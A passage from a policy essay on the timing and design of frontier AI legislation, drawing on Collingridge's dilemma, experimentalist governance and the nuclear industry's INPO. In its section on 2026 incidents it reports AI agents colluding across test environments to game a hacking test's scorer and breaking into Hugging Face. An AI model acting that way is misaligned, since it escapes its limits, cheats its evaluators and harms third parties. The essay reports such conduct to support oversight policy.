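Lock-in and industry opposition also predict different effects from earlier laws. If early designs lock in, each new copy should make the next state less likely to depart from the design, even where the industry has no more influence than before. If opposition keeps laws weak, a law's strength should depend on how hard companies fight it in that state, regardless of how many other states have acted. So far the third law is stricter than the second, which counts against lock-in, but three laws are too few to be sure. Michigan's bill, which could become a fourth, requires audits and uses its own cost tests instead of 10²⁶. If legislators there replaced both with California's wording without pressure from companies, opposition could not explain the change. Keeping the audits would not clearly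 count against lock-in, because legislators might have copied Illinois.

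## When to turn practice into law

The right time to legislate depends on how much lawmakers will learn by waiting and how hard it will be to fix a mistake. If a legislature could never amend its first law on frontier AI, it would have good reason to wait until it knew what to include. The audits that Illinois added suggest that early AI laws aren't that rigid, but OSHA's list of chemicals shows that a rule can stay wrong for decades.

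### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become "costly and slow".

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they couldn't have foreseen air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

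Collingridge thought that better forecasting was hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon undo that damage. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost" (Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). When nobody knows that cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money.

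Collingridge's advice about technologies also suits laws. A duty to publish a safety report is a good early rule by his standard, because a legislature can repeal it a year later and companies will have lost little more than the time they spent on paperwork. A licensing agency built around one kind of test is riskier.

He also thought competition makes mistakes harder to correct, because rivals concentrate on advancing along one path and stop exploring others. Frontier AI fits this description well. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause largely because it expected competitors to carry on.

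### Objections to the dilemma

Croy's main objection is that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and nobody can tell early on how much to spend. People who couldn't foresee air pollution in 1908 couldn't have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, in which case the money spent on flexibility would be wasted. Collingridge denies that anyone can predict a technology's effects, so he leaves no way to decide on the amount.

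Croy also thinks most technologies fall somewhere between those whose effects are completely unknown and those whose effects become known too late. An electric car was a new technology in 1990, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the first petrol cars. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) similarly complain that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late". They add that strictly applying his criteria could stop people from developing new technologies at all.

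*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well since the 1970s, a better record than the dilemma suggests. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, as when a new factory process emits a known pollutant. In nuclear power and aviation, the risks are harder to calculate, but a limited number of expert organisations run the equipment and almost everyone accepts strict precautions. Risks have been much harder to control where scientists discovered a new way of causing harm, where the risk depended on how people used the technology, or where the technology was too loosely defined to regulate as one thing. The article puts AI in this last group.

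This suggests that lawmakers can regulate different AI risks at different times. A model that helps somebody produce a known pathogen is a new way to cause a familiar harm, and governments already know a lot about pathogens. They know less about models escaping their developers' control, which is a newer kind of danger. Only a few companies train the most capable models, which should make control easier, but these companies don't agree on precautions the way airlines do.

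### Two designs and five years

An example shows what waiting has to achieve. Suppose a legislature is choosing between two designs for an AI law, audits of companies' own frameworks or tests by the government, and each is equally likely to be right. The right design is worth 100 a year to society, the wrong one is worth 20, and having no law is worth nothing. The legislature counts the benefits over the next five years.

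If lawmakers choose a design now and never change it, the law is worth an average of 60 a year, or 300 over five years. If they wait a year and learn which design is right, they get nothing in the first year and 100 in each of the next four, for a total of 400. If they wait and learn nothing, they still have to guess, and four years at an average of 60 total only 240.

Let *p* be the chance that the legislature learns the answer during the year. Waiting is then worth 240 + 160*p*. This exceeds 300 only if *p* is greater than 60/160, or 37.5 percent.

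The legislature can also pass a law now and correct it later. If it is certain to learn the answer within a year, it gets 60 in the first year and 400 over the next four years. Half the time its first guess will be wrong, and correcting the law subtracts *c* from that total. This option is therefore worth 460 − *c*/2 on average, which is better than waiting if *c* is below 120.

| Choice | First year | Next four years | Total |
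|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law now and never change it | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Wait, and learn which design is right | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Pass a law now, with a correction costing 60 | 60 | 370 | 430 |
| Pass a law now, with a correction costing 200 | 60 | 300 | 360 |

The case for acting now and correcting later is stronger when the legislature may not learn the answer. It keeps the first year's benefit either way, and pays for a correction only if it learns it was wrong. If the chance of learning the answer is 50 percent, waiting is better only when a correction would cost more than 240.

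The example assumes that a legislature can pass a law as soon as it knows what to write. If passing it takes another year, waiting yields only three good years, worth 300, even when learning is certain. That is no better than guessing at the start and never changing the law.

But the example assumes that a wrong law still does some good. If the wrong design did damage worth 50 a year, say by driving careful developers out of business, a law passed now would be worth an average of only 25 in its first year. It would beat waiting only if a correction cost less than 50. People who expect bad AI laws to do harm therefore have a much better case for waiting than people who expect them merely to be useless.

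The law can also change what people learn. A duty to disclose test results should raise *p*, while requiring every company to use the same test might lower it, because nobody would find out whether another test was better.

The most important omission is irreversible harm. Suppose that each year without the right law carries a 2 percent chance of a disaster costing 10,000, which the right design would prevent and the wrong one wouldn't. Waiting a year then adds an expected loss of 200, while passing a law with an even chance of being right adds only 100. If the legislature is certain to learn the answer within the year, acting now is better as long as correcting a wrong law costs less than 320, compared with 120 when there is no risk of disaster. If the chance of a disaster is only 0.02 percent a year, the limit is just 122.

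Much of the disagreement over timing is therefore about that probability, which nobody knows. Averages also obscure the fact that the people killed in a disaster gain nothing from the better law that follows.

### Waiting, acting early and setting triggers

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), the policy researcher Anton Leicht made one of the better cases for waiting. He argued that safety advocates had tried to regulate technologies that did not yet exist, such as models that could assist large cyberattacks or agents that could escape their users. He wrote this in December 2024, more than two months after the veto of California's SB 1047, when the bill's opponents were still well organised.

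Leicht accepted that the risks were real but thought early bills were bad politics. Companies notice the paperwork at once, while nobody can see the benefit of preventing a future danger. Advocates also lose credibility if the dangers don't appear soon. Leicht thought this had already happened with AI-designed pathogens, where some officials came to see the risk as more urgent than the evidence justified.

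Leicht would have used the first wave of public attention to build government institutions, such as the AI safety institutes. Such institutions provoked much less opposition than binding rules, and their advice would carry weight once the dangers became concrete. In terms of the example, he thought that the legislature would learn a lot by waiting and that a premature law would make the next one harder to pass. He conceded that his argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller incidents as warnings.

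People who want to legislate before a disaster doubt that the warnings will come in time. Christiano argued in 2023 that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately, and even Newsom's veto message said that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe. Lawmakers mostly did wait for disasters before regulating food, chemicals and electricity, but those disasters were limited enough for them to learn and try again. *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly qualifies its own success stories, saying that late controls can count as a success only if the damage in the meantime isn't sudden or irreversible.

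Others would pass a law now but have its duties begin only when a model reaches a stated capability. This turns Karnofsky's if-then commitments into legislation. It partly answers Leicht, because the law puts little burden on companies until the danger exists. It also means the legislature doesn't have to pass a bill in the middle of a crisis.

The proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is an extreme version because it would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition and performance. A sympathetic opinion piece in Common Dreams argued that Congress should regulate what AI agents may do in the real world as well as how intelligent they appear on a benchmark.

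A capability trigger works only if someone has named the right capability in advance. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, so a statute that copied its triggers would not have applied when the company's own model turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking. A statute that copied OpenAI's list, which includes cybersecurity, would have done better. Triggers also require measurement, and if experts disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold, as they did over Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the duties may begin only after a long dispute. A limit on what agents may do avoids this problem, because a company doesn't have to measure its agents' capabilities before forbidding them to enter other people's computers.

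### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to legislate early, before the details are known. The law would begin with broad principles, for example that developers must reduce the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators would add more specific rules as good practices emerged.

Specific rules are easier to enforce and tell companies exactly what to do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles are more adaptable and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which safeguards work, but they create more uncertainty and are more expensive to enforce. Schuett and colleagues would have each requirement set by a body that can update it quickly enough. Legislation usually takes longest to update, so the statute should contain the general duty and leave most of the detail to others. They would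 still write some specific rules at the start, such as a list of what developers must report about their models.

The proposal depends on close supervision. Schuett and colleagues wanted regulators to have investigative powers and perhaps staff based permanently in developers' offices. Independent bodies would test models and check whether companies followed their own policies. Governments would also urgently have to build expertise so that officials could eventually make these judgments without outside help.

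California and New York adopted the flexibility but little of the supervision. Their laws don't require developers to keep risk at an acceptable level, so even a capable inspector would have no general standard to enforce. New York's bill included such a standard, a ban on unreasonable risk, but Governor Hochul had it removed. The European Union's approach is closer to what Schuett and colleagues had in mind, though its AI Office began enforcement with a small staff.

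The proposal's weakest assumption is that regulators can judge a company's safeguards much more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is probably true of a filter, because an expert can attack it and see what gets through. It is less true of automated AI research, as the dispute over Anthropic's threshold showed. Schuett and colleagues accept that a law with more specific rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

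Regulation also doesn't always move from principles to rules. America's nuclear regulator started with detailed requirements and became more principle-based from the 1990s. By then the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and critics still considered them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that the regulator could write detailed rules early because the military had developed the technology and the government initially knew more than the industry. AI companies, by contrast, know more than the government.

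### The release of Mythos

Two events in 2026 tested these positions. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could independently find thousands of flaws in major operating systems. Sixteen months earlier, Leicht had listed models that could assist large cyberattacks among technologies that did not yet exist.

According to CSIS, the Trump White House then briefly considered, for the first time, requiring review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the models might be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June made the review voluntary. The government's testing centre, CAISI, also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, as it already did for Anthropic and OpenAI.

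Mythos showed that a predicted danger had arrived, and officials took it seriously. It also showed that one developer would hold back a model without a law requiring it. It couldn't show what a less cautious developer would have done with the same model, which legislators would most like to know when deciding whether to make review compulsory.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the second event, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, according to an extract on the blog beSpacific (2026).

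The investigators found that between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to try to learn how the test was scored and then trick the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that under their agreement with OpenAI they didn't examine whether the company's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated, or whether the planned fixes were adequate.

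Legislators needed answers to those questions. The investigation provides strong evidence that agents can coordinate and break out of a test, but it wasn't designed to establish which safeguards would have stopped them. It therefore strengthens the case for having some law but offers little evidence about which design is right. In the example, *p* is the chance of learning which design is right, and a frightening incident can leave it almost unchanged.

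The break-in showed lawmakers that duties to report incidents were too narrow. According to Whitford (2026), *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, these duties didn't cover serious incidents in training and testing that don't pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Lawmakers can easily fix this by broadening a definition, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### What lawmakers did with the evidence

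On July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Reuters (2026) reported that members of Congress had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models.

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, argued for a kill switch by pointing out that OpenAI's agents had roamed the internet unchecked for four days. But a kill switch helps only if somebody knows which model to stop. Hugging Face ended the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so federal officials would probably have learned what to switch off only after the attack was over. Better monitoring would have been more useful, at least in this case.

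Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) concluded that frontier systems need to be better tested and secured. Few people would disagree, but the bills in Congress differ over who should do the testing and what should happen when a model fails.

Congress also tried to find out more. On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI that it had "redacted many important details" about the incident, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before Hawley's subcommittee on September 30. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he said it was critical for policymakers to have reliable information about what AI systems had done.

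Lawmakers who wait for evidence may not get it without a law. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, pointed out that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the break-in. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony. Companies hold most of the evidence and can decide how much to share, which is a serious problem for the argument that lawmakers should wait for it.

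By December 4, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. The authorities that could act, in California and the EU, were using existing laws.

### How long a statute takes

People who study technology policy call the gap between fast innovation and slow law the "pacing problem". Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, attributes it partly to users, who quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, and partly to governments that have become worse at adapting.

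AI models can change a lot between a bill's introduction and the date it takes effect. New York's legislature received the RAISE Act in March 2025, and the final version takes effect in January 2027, 22 months later. Anthropic illustrates a normal year of progress as a ninefold gain in effective computing power, which combines computing power and better algorithms. At that rate, the gain over 22 months would be about 56-fold. This wouldn't make models 56 times as harmful, but a rule drafted to fit the models of March 2025 would apply to very different ones by the time it took effect.

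New capabilities can also arrive within a single legislative session. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, less than five months after the restricted release of Mythos in April. Even after a law passes, its main duties may not take effect for another 18 months, as with Illinois's audits.

AI progresses rapidly, so a legislature that waits for good evidence before it starts drafting may end up acting on evidence about obsolete models, the same problem Anthropic had with its laboratory trial. This is a reason to give regulators their powers early, but also to keep technical details out of the statute, because a precise threshold will become outdated as quickly as the evidence behind it. In 2014, the electricity regulator FERC could act on physical security within months because Congress had given it the power to order new standards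 in 2005.

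## Laws designed to keep learning

FERC knew the power grid needed better physical security because gunmen had attacked a substation, but most bad rules fail less visibly. To correct them, someone has to compare how they work in different places and report the results to someone who can change them. Legal scholars call a system built to do this experimentalist governance. The new AI laws include several parts of such a system but mostly leave out the comparison.

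### Broad goals and revisable rules

*A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (Dorf and Sabel, 1998) argued that national problems are too varied, and change too fast, for a legislature to settle most cases in advance. It proposed that local bodies be free to try their own solutions in return for sharing what they learned. Regulators would use the results to set standards based on the best current practice.

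In *Learning from Difference*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) found a similar cycle in European policy on subjects from electricity to medicines. EU institutions and member states jointly set a broad goal and ways to measure progress. National authorities pursue the goal as they see fit, but they must report their results and defend them to peers trying other methods. The participants then revise the goal, the measures and the procedures.

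The EU's water law of 2000 replaced seven detailed laws with the goal of "good" water status by 2015, and left much of what "good" meant undefined. National water officials set up a forum, which the law hadn't provided for, to develop indicators from what countries were already doing. The Commission uses the forum's benchmarks to compare countries. The EU's Code of Practice has a similarly open goal, that the risks from AI models be acceptable. But the water officials worked out indicators together, whereas each AI developer chooses its own.

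Sabel and Zeitlin described how these arrangements are meant to work but said they lacked the evidence to assess the results. Critics noticed this large gap. *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?* asks whether the concept is really new and what effect it has on policy outcomes.

### Penalty defaults

Peer review is weak if companies can ignore it without consequence. They can comply superficially or report only flattering results. Sabel and Zeitlin's answer is the penalty default, a fallback so unpleasant that everyone prefers to cooperate.

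The idea comes from contract law. Suppose a factory will lose a huge order if a spare part arrives late. If courts make the seller pay only for losses it could have foreseen, the factory has a reason to tell the seller about the risk before signing. The rule leads the factory to share information it would otherwise keep to itself, even though most buyers and sellers might prefer a different rule.

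A regulator can use the same method on an industry. From 1998 the Florence Electricity Forum brought together European energy regulators, ministries, companies and consumer groups twice a year to discuss rules for a common market. When talks stalled, the European Commission threatened to use competition law. Competition law works case by case and after the event, so it couldn't have produced the detailed rules the market needed, but it could have left the parties blocking agreement worse off than a compromise would have. The Commission also threatened to propose legislation, which worked especially well in disputes over charges for sending power across borders.

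Some scholars see the forum as ordinary bargaining with a government that could take over if the talks failed. Sabel and Zeitlin reply that the Commission couldn't have done the job itself, and that the threat worked because everyone knew an imposed solution would turn out badly. Similarly, governments can delay or ban a frontier AI model, but few officials could write a good test for it.

Existing AI laws contain little that would work as a penalty default. A developer in California that writes a weak framework faces no harsher alternative. New York bars large developers from operating a frontier model without a current statement of who owns them, but imposes no consequence as severe for poor safety results. In the EU, a company that refuses to sign the Code must prove compliance some other way. Meta refused anyway, so this requirement evidently isn't enough to make every company cooperate.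 Signatories can also withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Compulsory government approval might work better as a penalty default. Carpenter and Ezell examined whether regulators could approve frontier models as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. They found that the approach fits poorly for several reasons, including the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about the harms. These are good objections to approval as everyday policy, but a penalty default only has to be less attractive to companies than cooperating. A law could let developers release models on their own judgment if they submitted comparable test results and incident reports to a common body, and require all others to wait for approval. The threat might not be credible, because officials might hesitate to impose a procedure they expected to work badly.

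### Nuclear plants and Project XL

Dorf and Sabel's best example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Plants report safety problems to a shared network. INPO's staff separate the dangerous events from the harmless ones, analyse the causes, and send every plant a report on how to prevent them from happening again.

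Inspectors then check whether each plant has used these reports. They prepare for a week, then spend two weeks of 12-hour days watching the plant at work. Up to six of them are experts on loan from other utilities. The results go to the utility's chief executive and board, so that middle managers can't soften them. Once a year INPO ranks all the plants at a meeting of the chief executives. It can't fine a utility, but it can suspend its membership, and it sends its evaluations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can impose fines.

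Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell by 80 percent between 1980 and 1990, and plants triggered their safety systems 60 percent less often in 1990 than in 1985. Dorf and Sabel call INPO an "unqualified success story" on these two measures. The figures don't isolate INPO's effect, because there was no group of American plants outside the scheme and the NRC was also demanding changes after the accident. They do show that an industry can share information about its failures for a decade while its safety record improves.

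Two programmes at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went badly. Under Project XL, the agency waived permit requirements for companies that promised better environmental results and enough information to monitor them. The Common Sense Initiative invited companies and other interested groups in six industries to propose reforms. By 1998, Project XL had produced many more failed negotiations than agreements, and the Common Sense Initiative had not delivered the promised reforms.

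Dorf and Sabel blame the programmes' vague legal limits, which left nobody knowing which experiments the EPA could authorise, and the lack of any way to pool results, which left officials with no standard for judging a proposed change to the rules. The two programmes are weaker evidence for pooling than INPO is, because the legal problem alone might have caused many negotiations to fail and both programmes were still young in 1998.

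In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found little evidence that the benefits to participating firms led to better regulation. The paper concludes that regulators must state their aims in advance, keep negative results, collect evidence in comparable forms and have an established route for changing guidance or rules.

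### How well frontier AI fits

Sabel and Zeitlin set two conditions: policymakers recognise that they don't know how to reach their goals, and no single actor can impose its preferred solution on the rest.

Frontier AI meets the condition of uncertainty. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, considers fundamental uncertainty the main difference between AI and earlier digital technologies, whose risks mostly had precedents. Developers are uncertain too, as Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds shows. But they know far more about their own models than regulators do, so regulators can't assume that developers will be eager to learn from anyone else.

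Power is also divided. No government can set rules for the whole world, and Crum expects the EU's AI Act to become one of several approaches that regulators copy from selectively. Within a country, the legislature can overrule companies but needs their knowledge to write workable rules. This is roughly the balance the theory calls for, although a company with enough political influence can upset it by blocking any rule it dislikes.

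INPO also depended on the utilities' fear of one another's mistakes. The main study of INPO, by Joseph Rees, is called *Hostages of Each Other*. AI developers have some of the same fear, since OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led to bills that would bind all of them. But AI developers compete for the same customers, while American utilities in the 1980s mostly sold power in separate territories. A company loses little by sharing a warning about a new jailbreak. Evidence about automated research may reveal how to build better models, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's assessment. Developers will probably find it easiest to pool information about attacks and security failures.

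### What the existing provisions can revise

*MARLA* compares the AI Act with experimentalist governance and finds that the Act lacks a common framework connecting its many sources of evidence. Buscemi and colleagues, one of whom works at the European AI Office, propose a cycle in which companies and regulators translate a legal requirement into a test, run it, report the result, learn from many reports, and adapt the rules. They deliberately don't say how to turn a legal term such as "robustness" into a test, which they admit is the hard part. The proposal mainly covers AI systems in high-risk uses, but the same cycle is useful for assessing laws on frontier models.

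| Provision | What it can change | Missing step |
|---|---|---|
| California's yearly review of definitions, from January 2027 | Which models and developers the act covers, if the legislature agrees | Reviewing what counts as an incident |
| California's duty to justify changes to a framework | The developer's own framework | Comparing the reasons different companies give |
| California's incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing directly | Telling other developers what went wrong |
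| The EU Code's review, at least every two years | The Code, for companies that sign the new version | A stated procedure for comparing companies' results |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Reporting rules, plus recommendations on the act | A method for analysing the reports |

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires California's Department of Technology to reconsider three definitions each year: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. The review could correct the outdated computing threshold, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that any such threshold written into law must be changeable. But the department doesn't have to reconsider the definition of a critical safety incident,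 which mattered most when OpenAI's agents escaped.

The confidential summaries of risks from internal use are probably the richest information that California collects from developers. The act allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The yearly public report leaves them out too. Legislators could therefore revise the law without seeing the summaries.

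The EU has more ways to revise its rules. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that the Act will be hard to amend, but that the Commission can change some provisions through secondary legislation, and that standards and the Code can change separately. Companies that sign the Code must attach a changelog to every new version of their framework, saying how and why it changed. If the AI Office compared these changelogs, it could see whether several companies had abandoned the same test for the same reason.

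The Office could discuss such findings in the Signatory Taskforce, a forum it chairs. It announced the Taskforce in February 2026 to help companies apply the Code consistently (Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026)). At the fourth meeting, on July 17, members discussed how to carry out particular safety measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The Taskforce resembles the Florence Forum in that the regulator and the companies meet regularly. It would be more like INPO if the companies also presented their own failures and let the other companies question them.

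New York's office has the strongest combination of powers. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), its rule-making power extends to information about what happened after an incident. The office could therefore require developers to describe causes and remedies in a common format. It isn't clear whether it may also use the reports to warn other developers.

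California's SB 53 has no sunset clause, a provision that makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Such a clause forces a review, but it helps only if the people whose support is needed to renew or replace the law want to avoid the expiry. If SB 53 had one, developers who disliked the act's duties could simply wait for them to expire. The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for only three years. Developers who feared a return to 50 sets of rules would then have had a reason to help Congress write a lasting federal law. That makes the expiring bar a fairly good penalty default, whether or not the sponsors intended one.

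### Pooling failures

Developers are more likely to notice a shared flaw if they compare incidents. Suppose a flaw in the way companies isolate their test computers causes an escape about once every five years at each company, and these escapes happen independently. One company has only about a 6 percent chance of seeing two or more within two years, so it will probably treat the first as bad luck. If five companies pool their reports, the chance of seeing at least two in the same period is about 59 percent.

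Readers of incident reports will recognise a pattern only if the reports describe causes. California's anonymous, aggregated report could list two escapes without revealing that both started with the same flaw. Developers who read it would have reason to worry but wouldn't know what to fix.

Secrecy towards the public is less of an obstacle to learning than it seems. INPO's reports are confidential too, and in 1992 a federal appeals court held that the NRC didn't have to release them under freedom of information law. Critics complain that the NRC's public reports present a sanitised version. Supporters answer that plants criticise themselves more openly in private. Dorf and Sabel think INPO is more secretive than it needs to be, but its lessons still reach every plant and the NRC. California keeps its incident reports from the public but has no procedure for sending the lessons to other developers,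 so it gets little of the benefit of secrecy despite the drawbacks.

### Expertise, data and speed

One objection is that officials don't know enough to judge what companies tell them. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, writes that the United States has "no reliable way to measure frontier AI risk" and no institution built to measure it. Peer review partly answers this objection, because engineers from one company can spot a bad explanation from another. In 1991, INPO borrowed one in seven of its staff from nuclear plants. But peers can go easy on each other, so a regulator still needs enough experts of its own to notice when they do.

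*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes leaving most of the work to licensed private bodies that compete to find better tests and standards. This could bring in expertise that governments can't afford. However, a body that competes for customers has a reason to keep its best methods secret, so the government would have to make sharing them a condition of the licence.

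Companies also control the data. A penalty default or penalties for misleading reports could help. The Toxic Release Inventory suggests that even imperfect data is worth having. The EPA did little to verify the inventory's figures and couldn't fine companies for inaccuracies, but researchers were still able to use this public database to test Responsible Care.

The complaint about speed is harder to answer. Two years may pass between reviews of the EU's Code, and AI models change a great deal in that time. In their statement with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter asked for rare emergency updates that could take effect immediately. They also wanted a unit to follow technical developments, which was nobody's job because staff were too busy with urgent deadlines.

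Regulators don't have to change the formal rules every time they learn something. INPO can warn every plant about a faulty valve without waiting for the NRC to write a regulation. Guidance is also quicker to change than a statute. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act defines serious incidents with AI systems in mind, so the definition fits frontier models poorly. The Commission partly fixed this in its guidelines by including serious cybersecurity breaches. A court could still reject that reading, so legislators should eventually correct the definition.

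### When one error is too many

Experimentalists expect mistakes and plan to learn from them. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI, because no regulator can prevent harms that nobody can foresee. That attitude is reasonable when the harm is a chatbot's bad tax advice, but it does not answer concerns about a pandemic.

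One option is to learn from near misses. INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, could see that a plant was shutting down too often without waiting for another accident like Three Mile Island. Frontier AI also produces many small failures, such as OpenAI's repeated losses of control during testing, but California's reporting duty is narrow and probably misses most of them. Near misses reveal less about dangers that aren't preceded by smaller failures, such as a model that helps somebody make a pathogen on the first attempt.

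*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) suggests testing rules in computer simulations before anyone applies them to real companies. A simulation might show that a revenue threshold would lead developers to split into smaller firms. But it can reveal only the consequences of behaviour its designers built in, so it would miss the most worrying behaviour of future models, which nobody has thought to include.

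The better reply is to limit what people may experiment with. Dorf and Sabel describe how Gifford Pinchot managed America's public lands in the early twentieth century. He wanted short leases and fees that officials could adjust as they learned, but also a ban on uses, such as overgrazing, that would do irreparable harm. An AI law could likewise let developers try different tests, report formats and monitoring systems while fixing a minimum standard for protecting model weights, since revising the law later can't recover stolen weights. This approach requires lawmakers to identify irreversible mistakes in advance, which is fairly easy for stolen weights and engineered pathogens but not for automated AI research, because experts still disagree about when the danger begins.
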